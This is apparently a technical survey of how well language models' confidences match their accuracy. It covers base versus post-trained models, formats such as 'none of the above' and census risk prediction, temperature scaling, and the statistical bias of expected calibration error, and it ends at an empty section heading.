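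### A probe that predicts calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues also ran their proposed test by training a small set of extra weights to predict a model's answers from the question alone. They trained on 50 sampled answers to each GSM8K question, reduced to their short form. For the reasoning style, this meant predicting the final answer without first generating the reasoning that would lead to it.

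They then measured how well the trained version, or probe, predicted the model's answers on 2,000 new questions:

$$\text{gap} = \text{log loss of the probe on the model's answers} - \text{entropy of the model's answers}$$

The gap is zero if the probe gives each answer the same probability as the model does. Suppose a model answers 72 in 60% of samples and 70 in 40%. The entropy of its answers is 0.673. A probe that gives each of the two answers 50% has a log loss of 0.693, so the gap is 0.02. A probe that gives 1% to each of 100 numbers has a log loss of 4.605, so the gap is 3.93.

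The experiment covered Qwen 2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three styles. The original model was well calibrated where the gap was small. The gap was large and calibration was poor for the reasoning style and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

Training the probe requires no answer key, so someone who has a set of questions without answers could use it to predict whether a base model's answer frequencies will be calibrated on those questions.

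The evidence for the probe comes from only 15 combinations of model and style, all from one model family and one set of questions. Five of the 15 use reasoning, and the style alone would have been enough to predict their poor calibration. The smallest model's sentences are a better test, because the probe correctly identified them as poorly calibrated, while a rule based only on style would have classed them as calibrated.

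### The grouping model and the vote

Answer frequency depends on which answers are judged to mean the same thing. For mathematical answers in the short and reasoning styles, Nakkiran and colleagues extracted the final answer with simple text rules. For everything else, they used a second language model, the post-trained version of Qwen3 14B, to reduce each response to a core answer. Its instructions included spelling out abbreviations and shortening "Seattle, Washington" to "Seattle". For the factual questions, it also judged whether pairs of answers agreed.

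Grouping mistakes change the confidence. Suppose 30 of 50 answers to a question about a date are 1889 and 15 are 1887. If the grouping model treats the two years as equivalent, the confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If, on another question, it fails to match "Seattle, WA" with "Seattle", it splits one answer into two and the confidence falls. The same grouping determines whether the model's answer counts as correct, so a mistake can also change the measured accuracy. A lenient grouping model could raise both the confidence and the measured accuracy, which would hide some of its errors.

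Base models were also well calibrated when they answered mathematical questions with just a number, where the researchers needed only text rules to group the answers, so the main result does not depend solely on the grouping model. Cole and colleagues grouped PaLM's answers by exact match, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Using a trained model to judge whether two answers were equivalent did not meaningfully improve calibration. The grouping method probably matters more for sentences, which rarely match word for word.

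The confidence also applies to the most common answer, which may not be the one a user sees. Someone who draws a single answer to the clips problem has a 60% chance of getting the right one, so a confidence of 0.6 is accurate for them. It is too low only for someone who draws many solutions and takes the most common answer. Cole and colleagues avoided this mismatch by first having the model answer with the most likely token at each step, then counting how many samples matched that answer.

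Answer frequency takes 50 answers to produce one confidence, while sequence likelihood takes a single pass through the model. In Cole and colleagues' test, sequence likelihood ranked answers nearly as well, so it may be enough if the aim is only to pick out the most doubtful answers. Estimating how many answers in a batch are wrong requires calibration, and the evidence of calibration is much stronger for answer frequency at temperature 1, as long as the model answers directly.

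## Task formats in which base models are poorly calibrated

Base models are often well calibrated when they choose a letter or give a short answer, but fairly small changes to the task can make them poorly calibrated. Without worked examples, raw letter probabilities can be too low and P(True) is unreliable. Models that reason before answering mathematical questions tend to be underconfident. Calibration is also worse when "none of the above" is an option, when the model must write out an option in full, when the answer is a matter of chance, and when the question is about a particular person's circumstances.

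A base model may be poorly calibrated on a task format because the format is rare in training text, because the model lacks a skill that the task requires, or because the correct probabilities differ from how often people write each answer.

### "None of the above"

Kadavath and colleagues changed the last option of multiple-choice questions to "none of the above". For example, their question about the first president of the United States offered (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) none of the above. On MMLU, they replaced option D with "none of the above". This can make a question ambiguous or impossible to answer, but they thought the new version made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

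Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply along with calibration, partly because the models were biased against the new option, D. Suppose D is right on 25% of questions and a model gives it an average probability of 10%. The model is then 15 points too low on D and, because the four probabilities add up to 1, 15 points too high on the other three combined.

One possible explanation is that exam writers rarely use "none of the above", or use it mostly as filler. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found it in only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 original questions. But a model that had only learned the wrong frequency should improve with worked examples. If option D, "none of the above", is right about a quarter of the time, it would be the correct answer in about five of 20 examples. Yet 20 examples did not help Kadavath and colleagues' models.

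A better explanation is that a "none of the above" option requires the model to estimate how likely each of the other options is by itself, while an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires it to estimate how likely they are relative to each other. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 8%, 4% and 4% to three options presented one at a time. If one of the three must be right, these become 50%, 25% and 25%. Separate probabilities of 48%, 24% and 24% would give the same result. But the probability of "none of the above" should be 84% in the first case and 4% in the second.

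Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, found that several open models often failed to choose "none of the above" when it was correct. For each model, they selected MMLU questions that it answered correctly whatever the order of the options, then replaced the right answer with "none of the above". Without worked examples, Llama 3 8B chose "none of the above" on 18% of these questions, Llama 3 70B on 23% and Mixtral 8x7B on 25%. Picking a letter at random would score 25%. Adding worked examples in which "none of the above" was correct raised Mixtral's score to 40% but lowered Llama 2 13B's from 17% to 7%.

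Wang and colleagues also asked about each option separately. Llama 3 8B accepted 93% of the right answers and 56% of the wrong ones, so on a question with four options it would accept 2.6 on average. They don't say whether the Llama and Mixtral models had post-training, so this is only indirect evidence about base models.

The weakness also affects models other than base models. Tam and colleagues tested 28 models that reasoned before answering, and accuracy fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the right answer but changed little when it was a wrong option. The fall was much smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer and then find that it isn't listed. This fits the explanation that models have difficulty judging options without comparing them.

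Training can make a model choose "none of the above" more often, but the model also needs to learn when that option is right. When Tam and colleagues further trained a post-trained Llama 3 8B on questions with this option, its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% where "none of the above" was right and fell from 64% to 55% where it was wrong.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports the average confidence and accuracy of newer base models in a "none of the above" setting. Qwen2.5 32B had a confidence of 67% and an accuracy of 59%, DeepSeek-V2-Lite had 35% and 46%, and Llama 3.2 3B had 53% and 50%. If these are confidences in the top answer, the ECE is at least about 8 points for Qwen and 11 for DeepSeek. Newer base models can therefore still be miscalibrated on such questions, but these averages don't show how much of the error comes from the "none of the above"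 option.

### Options that the model must write out

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was poorer in BIG-Bench's default format, which doesn't label the answer options with letters. This is probably because some options are harder to write out exactly than others.

Suppose a model would choose a long option 60% of the time and a short one 40%. When it chooses the long option, it copies it word for word only half the time and otherwise shortens or rephrases it. It copies the short option word for word 90% of the times it chooses it. The exact strings then have probabilities of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.45 and 0.55, so the short option appears more likely.

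Rescaling works with letters because an unfamiliar format lowers all their probabilities by the same factor. With written-out options, the factor varies.

This failure comes from the format and from how researchers measure confidence, and it can occur even when the model's underlying uncertainty is accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues' results support this view, since newer base models that answered in full sentences were well calibrated once the researchers grouped the answers by meaning. However, the direct comparison between letters and written-out options used the 2022 models, so it is unclear how much calibration newer models would lose.

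### Questions whose answer is a matter of chance

Lovering and colleagues tested whether models assign each colour the correct probability when someone draws a marble at random from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. They also used word problems, such as one in which lightning strikes a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, and prompts that ask for a random whole number from a short interval.

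When a prompt has two valid answers, such as blue and red, a model can put too little total probability on them or divide that probability badly between them. A model that gives each answer 20% makes the first error, because 60% goes to other words, though its division is almost perfect. A model that gives blue 20% and red 80% makes only the second.

Lovering and colleagues' main measure doesn't separate these errors. They call it the Wasserstein distance, but their worked examples match the straight-line distance between the correct probabilities *p* and the model's probabilities *π*:

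$$\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \pi_i)^2}$$

Both models just described have a distance of 0.42, so the paper also reports the total probability on the relevant answers. The table gives the ranges for eight base models with 7 billion to 47 billion parameters. The last column shows the distance for a baseline that puts nearly all its probability on one answer chosen at random.

| Prompts | Total probability on relevant answers | Distance | Distance of the random baseline |
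|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 30–54% | 0.47–0.60 | 0.71 |
| Word problems | 42–63% | 0.48–0.57 | 0.69 |
| Random numbers | 82–96% | 0.13–0.21 | 0.86 |

For colours, much of the distance comes from the probability assigned to other words. Llama 3.1 8B assigned the two colours a combined 38%. If a third of the marbles were red and the model had divided that 38% perfectly, its distance would still be 0.46. Its average distance was 0.55. Assigning probability to other words is not necessarily a mistake, since a sentence about marbles can continue in many ways that don't name a colour straight away.

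After rescaling, the entropy of the valid answers measures only how evenly a model divides probability among them. On colours, the base models' entropy was 0.02 to 0.13 bits above the correct value, and on word problems it was 0.07 to 0.17 bits below. (A fair coin has an entropy of one bit.) Base models therefore don't put nearly all the probability on one answer. But entropy doesn't show whether they favour the *right* answer, because a split of 60% to 40% has the same entropy as one of 40% to 60%.

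The base models' errors on colours and word problems were also larger when one number in the prompt was much more common in text than the other, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.71. Lovering and colleagues interpret this as an effect of word frequency. Another possible reason is that small numbers are more common than large ones, so two numbers with very different frequencies often differ greatly in size. A model that always split its probability evenly would then make its largest errors on the same prompts.

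The base models came much closer to the correct distribution on random numbers. Their most likely number had an average probability of 28%, compared with the correct 23%. Their entropy was slightly too high. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution within the interval, so the models must also have given some probability to numbers outside it.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) stated the desired probabilities in the prompt and drew 200 answers. The table shows the total variation distance for four of their five targets. The last column gives the distance for a model that chose every option equally often, regardless of the stated probabilities.

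| Stated probabilities | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each of five | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 70%, 30% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 40%, 10%, 0%, 10%, 40% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 50%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

With 200 draws, even a perfect model would miss a five-way target by about 0.05. The base models made some use of the stated probabilities when there were two options, but on the last target, which had five, they did no better than if they had ignored them. Models of this size seem unable to turn a list of five stated probabilities into matching probabilities of their own.

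Base models are also poorly calibrated when the prompt asks for a random number without listing any probabilities. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were fairly even, but 7 was the most common, and the 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than the 8-billion-parameter one. In rock-paper-scissors, the base models gave their most likely move a probability of around 50%, whereas an unpredictable player would give each move 33%.

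People also choose 7 too often when asked for a random number. A base model that has learned how often people write 7 is well calibrated on text but fails a test that requires a uniform distribution. The same may be true of the marbles, since someone writing a story about Tommy chooses a colour rather than drawing a marble at random. Much of the error on these prompts therefore arises because the target distribution differs from the one in text. The prompts' many possible continuations and the models' difficulty with stated probabilities also contribute.

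The newest base models in these tests, from 2024, still have this problem. OLMo 2, also from 2024, had an average distance of 0.24 on Jang and colleagues' five targets, slightly worse than the three models in the table.

### Predictions about particular people

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested models on questions whose probabilities can't be calculated from the prompt. They gave models descriptions of people from the 2018 US census survey and asked, for example, whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each prompt listed ten facts about the person, such as age and sex, followed by two lettered options. They rescaled the probabilities of the letters and averaged them over both orders of the options.

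In this task, two people with the same ten characteristics can have different incomes, so even the best possible model would often have to give a probability well away from 0 and 1. On an exam, such a model could give every correct answer a probability of 1.

Cruz and colleagues tested eight base models on five such questions. They calculated the ECE for the probability of the outcome itself, such as a high income, so a model that always gave 50% would have an ECE equal to the difference between 50% and the outcome's frequency.

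| Question | ECE, range | ECE, median | ECE of always giving 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 14–25% | 20% | 13% |
| Employment | 1–34% | 23% | 4% |
| Change of address | 7–41% | 17% | 23% |
| Travel time to work | 4–28% | 8.5% | 6% |
| Public health coverage | 4–41% | 27.5% | 20% |

On four of the five questions, the median base model was worse calibrated than one that always gave 50%. On income, all eight were.

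The models' probabilities were still informative about income. Llama 3 70B ranked people by their chance of a high income with an AUROC of 0.86, better than the 0.79 of a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million people. But its ECE was 20%, against 3% for the regression. Larger models tended to rank people better but were not reliably better calibrated.

On income, the base models' probabilities clustered around 50%, which made them underconfident. For example, if 80% of the people with a score of 55% have a high income, the score is 25 points too low. Averaging over both orders of the answer options may have contributed. A model that gives the letter A 90%, whichever option it stands for, will give each outcome exactly 50% after averaging.

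Llama 3 8B seems to have been overconfident when predicting employment, contrary to Cruz and colleagues' conclusion that base models consistently overestimate uncertainty. It was correct for 45% of people, close to the share who had a job, so it probably predicted a job for nearly everyone. Combined with an ECE of 34%, this suggests that it gave people an average probability of roughly 80% of having a job.

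A low ECE can be misleading here too. Gemma 2B had an ECE of 1% on employment, but its AUROC was 0.63 and its Brier score was 0.24. A model that predicted the average employment rate of about 46% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.25. Gemma was calibrated mostly because its probabilities stayed near that average.

Cruz and colleagues also asked the models to write the probability as a number. This reduced the ECE of Llama 3 70B from 25% to 5% on the employment task but raised it from 20% to 27% on the income task. Neither format was consistently better across the base models.

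The poor calibration probably comes from both an unfamiliar format and a missing skill. The models can often rank people by how likely they are to have a high income, but their probabilities don't match the actual frequencies. Few texts pair a list of census facts with a lettered question about income, so correcting these probabilities would barely lower the average pretraining loss. These base models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show whether newer ones do better. Because the errors vary widely between questions, Cruz and colleagues advise testing a model on some people whose outcomes are known before relying on its probabilities.

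## Calibration before and after post-training

Assistants built from base models are usually less well calibrated than the base models themselves. The two share an architecture and most of their training, so comparing them on the same questions shows what post-training changes. The comparison also tests the theory, which predicts that training on log loss produces calibration but does not predict the same for training on rewards.

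### GPT-4 on MMLU

The best-known comparison is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which show the model's calibration on the same subset of MMLU before and after post-training. OpenAI sorted the probabilities of all four answer letters into bins and plotted the share of correct options in each bin. The base model's points lie near the diagonal, while the post-trained model's lie well off it. Because the plots pool all the options, an ECE calculated from them would be smaller than one calculated from only the top answers.

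The pretrained and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in the exams OpenAI used, and the post-trained version did much better on TruthfulQA. The plots therefore suggest that post-training mainly changed how GPT-4 spread its probability over the answer options.

OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between responses determine the reward. It withheld further details of the training, so readers can't tell from the plots which step damaged calibration.

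### A temperature of 2.5

Kadavath and colleagues had already seen the same loss in 2022. In a quick experiment, they tested assistants they had made from their own base models by reinforcement learning. These assistants looked very poorly calibrated, but dividing their scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions.

The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning had made the scores about 2.5 times as large. This has the same effect as raising each of the base model's probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaling them to add up to 1:

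$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{2.5}}{\sum_j p_j^{2.5}}$$

For example, a base model might give four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, while the post-trained assistant gives them 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01. The order of the options is the same, but the distribution is much sharper. If the top option is right 60% of the time, the assistant is overconfident in it by 32 percentage points. A temperature of 2.5 restores the base model's probabilities.

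Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar result from earlier work on gender bias, where models trained by reinforcement learning scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. They also warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

### Why rewards sharpen a distribution

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two answers, and these match how often each is right. The model is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time if it samples from this distribution, and 60% of the time if it always gives the first answer. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the first probability towards 1, whereas log loss is lowest at 0.6.

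Developers usually limit this push with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. He and colleagues give the distribution that is optimal under such a penalty:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y) \times e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here *r* is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, suppose that people always prefer the right answer. The first answer then wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them gives it a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4). The new odds are

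$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

The reference model's odds already reflected how often each answer is right, and training on the reward counts that evidence a second time. The same formula holds whatever the starting probabilities, so a single temperature of 1 + 1/β (2.5 when β = 2/3) would restore calibration on all questions of this kind.

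This calculation assumes a calibrated reference model and a reward that depends only on correctness. Real rewards also depend on tone, length and much else. Even with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, no single temperature would restore calibration on all questions. With β = 1/3, a two-option question needs a temperature of 2.5 if the reference model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6, 2.1 if that probability is 0.9, and 1.6 if it is 0.99.

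### Llama, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat

He et al. compared the first Llama models with Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, and Llama 2 with Meta's own assistant, Llama-2-Chat. At every model size, the assistant had a higher average ECE across seven tasks than its base model. In larger models, the accuracy gap between base model and assistant shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap remained.

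Some individual tasks without worked examples were exceptions. On these, the prompt format made some base models look underconfident, and the assistant could have a lower ECE than the base model.

Bare exam questions may put assistants at a disadvantage, since assistants are trained for conversation. He et al. therefore repeated the test on MMLU with each question formatted as a conversation. With five worked examples, the assistants' accuracy and ECE were much the same as before.

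He and colleagues also tried the temperature of 2.5 on Llama-2-Chat 70B and reported the ECE for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The table shows five subjects and the average.

| Subject | ECE without correction | ECE at temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 31.3% | 7.7% |
| College mathematics | 24.7% | 7.7% |
| Moral scenarios | 37.3% | 19.3% |
| High-school psychology | 5.5% | 15.7% |
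| Jurisprudence | 7.2% | 23.5% |
| Average of all 57 subjects | 17.4% | 11.2% |

The ECE fell in 42 subjects and rose in 15. Every subject that started above 16% improved. Many subjects have only about 100 questions, so chance accounts for part of the remaining error, but it can hardly explain a rise from 7% to 24%.

A single temperature does not repair Llama-2-Chat's calibration on every subject, so either post-training sharpened its probabilities more on some subjects than on others, or the base model was not equally well calibrated on all of them. He et al. got a lower average, 9.6%, by fitting a separate temperature for each subject. They chose the temperature that brought Llama-2-Chat's probabilities closest to the base model's on five questions.

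### Imitation and preference training

Imitation training uses log loss, so in theory it can preserve calibration. The theory does not imply the same for the preference training that usually follows.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on the base model Mistral 7B, a version of it trained to imitate responses, and a further version made from that one by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It aims at the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a penalty, but doesn't use a separate reward model. They again measured confidence by answer frequency.

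The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the base model and the imitation-trained model. The DPO model started from the imitation-trained one, so comparing the three separates the effects of imitation training and DPO more cleanly than the GPT-4 plots do. But the comparison covers only one family of models and one preference method.

He and colleagues' results on imitation training suggest the opposite. They tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models on MMLU at different stages of post-training, without worked examples. Both imitation and preference training raised the models' confidence, whether or not accuracy improved. Vicuna, whose post-training used only imitation, was also overconfident.

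Their explanation is that imitation training shows the model a single response to each instruction, as if that response had a probability of 1. This can't be the whole reason, because pretraining also shows a single continuation of each text, and log loss is still lowest when the model predicts the true frequencies. The explanation does work if the model can memorise the responses. He and colleagues trained their Llama 2 model on the same data three times, and repeated training on the same examples also made Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers overconfident.

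The two studies also differ in that one looked at letters and the other at the frequency of whole answers. A rise in confidence improves calibration if the model starts out underconfident. So imitation can probably preserve calibration, but this may depend on the data and the number of passes over them.

### Medical questions and changed answers

In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 12 newer post-trained models on the medical entrance questions of MedMCQA. The ECE ranged from 20.6% for Qwen2.5 32B to 50.4% for Gemma 3 4B and averaged 31.9%. The base models in their comparison were generally better calibrated.

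For three of these models, the table also lists the base model's ECE on MedMCQA, taken from *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*. The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained | Post-trained, after one fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5% | 23.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0% | 32.4% | 6.0% |
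| Gemma 3 12B | 4.4% | 38.0% | 4.5% |

The method behind the last column needs no answer key. It sets the temperature so that the post-trained model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of its base model, giving less weight to most questions on which the two models' answers differ. Averaged over all 12 models, this lowered the ECE from 31.9% to 5.1%. For seven models tested on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, it lowered the ECE from 26.4% to 5.7%. Matching the base model's confidence would not work this well if that confidence were badly wrong, so the results are indirect evidence that the base models are at least roughly calibrated on these questions.

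A successful repair does not show that post-training only sharpens the base model's distribution. Sharpening preserves the order of the options, so each post-trained model would always choose the same answer as its base model. In *SupportCal*, the median pair of models chose different answers on 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of MathQA questions. Some of these may have been near-ties that a small change could flip, but post-training clearly did not always preserve the order.

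No temperature can reverse a change in which answer is most probable. Suppose the base model gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, while the post-trained model gives B the higher probability. Raising the temperature brings the two probabilities closer together but never puts A ahead. The closest match to the base model is an even split, which requires an infinite temperature. Fitting a temperature to many such questions therefore makes the post-trained model underconfident. When the researchers gave these questions the same weight as the others, calibration was best with about half of them included and got worse as they added the rest.

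In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo and colleagues converted the activity in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version into probabilities for the answer letters. On MMLU questions where the two models gave the same answer, their probabilities stayed similar to each other through the layers, although the post-trained model ended up more confident. Where they gave different answers, the probabilities diverged sharply at a middle layer. The sharpening account fits only the questions on which the models agreed.

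Even so, one temperature can work well for both groups together. In the same paper, a temperature fitted with an answer key lowered the ECE from 10.8% to 1.5% for the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.7% to 2.3% for the post-trained Qwen2.5 14B. Because temperature scaling doesn't change how the post-trained model ranks the possible answers, it can work as long as that model's scores still tend to be more concentrated on one answer when it is correct, even if some of its answers differ from the base model's.

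### Reasoning models on TriviaQA

Many newer assistants write out long reasoning before they answer. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared four of them with non-reasoning models on TriviaQA. They measured confidence by answer frequency over ten responses to each question. They report the ECE of each reasoning model and how much it differs from that of the comparison model, which gives the following figures:

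| Base model | Reasoning model | Post-training | ECE, base | ECE, reasoning | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 11.4% | 15.6% | 54.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3 14B Base | Qwen3 14B | Imitation only | 11.0% | 18.3% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation only | 11.2% | 12.7% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
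| GLM-4 32B Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 14.6% | 12.0% | 68.1% | 70.8% |

Yao and colleagues identify all four comparison models as base models. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone and imitation alone worsen calibration, but that combining them improves it. However, the improvement is small and comes from one pair of models. For the three other models with combined training, the paper reports only accuracy, and the comparison models had already undergone post-training.

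The researchers did not train these models themselves, so the pairs also differ in training data and amount of training. The difference in weights between GLM-4-Z1-32B and its comparison model is more than three times as large as in any other pair. This may reflect much more training, so the lower ECE need not come from combining the two methods.

The base models' errors of 11% to 15% are surprisingly large, given that Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated on the same question set. Part of the reason may be that the frequency of the most common answer overestimates its probability more with ten samples than with 50. If a model assigns a probability of 10% to each of ten answers, the most common one makes up about 27% of ten samples on average, compared with 17% of 50.

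DeepMath-Zero also doesn't fit the sharpening account. Its accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, while its ECE rose by only four. If both it and its base model were overconfident throughout, average confidence fell from about 66% to about 50%, whereas sharpening would have raised it. Some of its errors came from failing to finish its reasoning properly. In about 15% of its wrong responses on TriviaQA, it kept repeating the same flawed reasoning, and in about 4% its final answer contradicted its reasoning.

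Yao and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning or imitation alone removes information about uncertainty from the network's internal activity. Their evidence is the accuracy of small predictors trained on that activity. But nine of the ten accuracies they report for these predictors are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA, so the table may repeat the earlier results and can't support the conclusion as it stands.

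Base models that reason before answering tend to be underconfident on mathematical questions, so post-training does not always start from a well-calibrated model. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. On these tasks, matching a post-trained model's confidence to its base model's would replace one calibration error with another.

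## How strong the evidence is

The two most cited results on the calibration of base models come from Kadavath and colleagues, who tested Anthropic's models, and OpenAI, which tested GPT-4. Neither company had released the models it tested, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. They can only check whether open models behave the same way.

### The GPT-4 plots and the 2022 result

OpenAI's evidence is a pair of plots and a statement that the pretrained model is "highly calibrated". The plots show an ECE of 0.7% before post-training and 7.4% after it. OpenAI says the test questions were a subset of MMLU, but doesn't name the subjects or say how many questions there were. Readers therefore can't tell how much of each point's distance from the diagonal is due to chance, or whether another subset would have given different results.

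Because the plots pool all four answer letters, calibration errors at the same level of confidence can also cancel. Suppose half of the options with a probability of 0.4 are the model's top answers and half are its second choices. If 35% of the top answers and 45% of the second choices are right, the point for 0.4 lies exactly on the diagonal.

Kadavath and colleagues describe their tests in much more detail, but they tried various multiple-choice formats and took the worked examples in their prompts from the test sets. Both choices could have favoured good calibration.

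Searching for a good format could lower the measured ECE by luck, but only slightly. On 1,000 questions, the measured ECE of a well-calibrated model varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. If ten formats were equally good, the lowest ECE among them would be about 1.2 points below the average, or less than that if all ten were tested on the same questions. Because of the search, though, the results show only that the models were calibrated in a favourable format, and they might not be in most formats.

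Worked examples from the test set don't reveal the answer to a different question unless the two are near-duplicates, but a model can learn from them how often each answer is right. Learning those frequencies can't explain the result for lettered options, where calibration was typically good without examples, but it is a bigger concern for P(True), which was poorly calibrated without them.

Tests of open models remove most of the doubt about calibration on lettered options. *Mind the Gap* used a plain prompt without examples on all of MMLU, and none of the nine base models in its main comparison had an ECE above 3.1%. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, repeated the GPT-4 analysis on open models from five developers. They wrote four prompts and chose the one that gave the answer letters the most total probability. This choice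 doesn't depend on which answers are right, so they couldn't have picked a prompt because it made the models look calibrated.

The finding that post-training worsens calibration is also well supported. Müller and colleagues found this in most model families. Many post-trained models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter on almost every question, though Mistral's models were an exception. In all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on MMLU, the post-trained model had a higher ECE than its base model. The average was 22% for the post-trained models and 6% for the base models. When the post-trained models were given the base models' plain prompt instead of a conversation, their average was still 19%, so the conversation format explains little of the difference.

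The 2022 result for P(True) has much less support. It clearly replicated in only one of the six open base models on answer options from MMLU, and none of these tests included worked examples.

### Calibration error that arises by chance

Chance alone gives even a perfectly calibrated model a positive ECE. If the model's confidences are spread evenly between 25% and 100%, and each bin holds the same number of answers, the average ECE is roughly

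$$\text{ECE from chance} \approx 0.34\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of bins}}{\text{number of questions}}}$$

With ten bins and 1,000 questions, this is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. The table shows the average ECE that a ten-bin test would give for a perfectly calibrated model and for models overconfident by 4 or 10 points at every confidence level.

| Questions | Perfectly calibrated | Overconfident by 4 points | Overconfident by 10 points |
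|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6.7% | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| 14,000 | 0.9% | 4.0% | 10.0% |

Chance raises the measured calibration error of well-calibrated models but hardly changes it for poorly calibrated ones. It therefore can't make base models falsely appear calibrated, and it doesn't explain the large errors of post-trained models. But small tests are nearly useless for comparing well-calibrated models. On 250 questions, the measured errors of a perfectly calibrated model and one that is off by four points differ by less than a point on average.

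The chance error also depends on how many options are counted. On 1,000 four-option questions, counting all 4,000 probabilities instead of only the 1,000 for the top answers lowers it from 3.4 points to about 1.2. An ECE of 3% could therefore be due to chance in a paper that counts only top answers, but reflect real miscalibration in one that counts every option.

Chance error is also larger on hard questions. With 1,000 questions and ten bins, it is 1.7 points if every confidence is close to 95% and 4 points if every one is close to 50%. Müller and colleagues found a substantially higher ECE on grade-school mathematics and on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, than on MMLU. Their main tests used samples of 250 questions per dataset. If the test with answer letters used the same samples, chance could account for several points of each ECE and part of the difference between datasets.

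*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias in simulations based on image classifiers. In one, the researchers repeatedly drew 200 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model and calculated the ECE with 15 bins of equal width. The ECE was consistently large, and the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Using bins with equal numbers of predictions reduced the bias, as did subtracting an estimate of the chance error in each bin.

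The bias can lead researchers to choose the wrong method for correcting a model's confidences. Roelofs and colleagues compared three such methods on ten image classifiers. The method with the lowest standard ECE also had the lowest true error, by their best estimate, for only three of the classifiers. The two matched for seven when they used a version of ECE that adds bins only as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence.

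Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins altogether. They divide the test questions into several parts and use all but one to judge whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence *c*. On the remaining part, they calculate the average of

$$s(c) \times (\text{outcome} - c)$$

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s*(*c*) is −1 where the other parts indicated overconfidence and +1 where they indicated underconfidence. Suppose 60% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. If the other parts correctly show overconfidence, the result is −1 × (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.1, which is the true error. If they point the wrong way, it is −0.1. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected result is zero whichever sign they give. The estimate is therefore never too high on average, whereas the ordinary ECE usually is on small tests.

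### Errors that cancel between subjects

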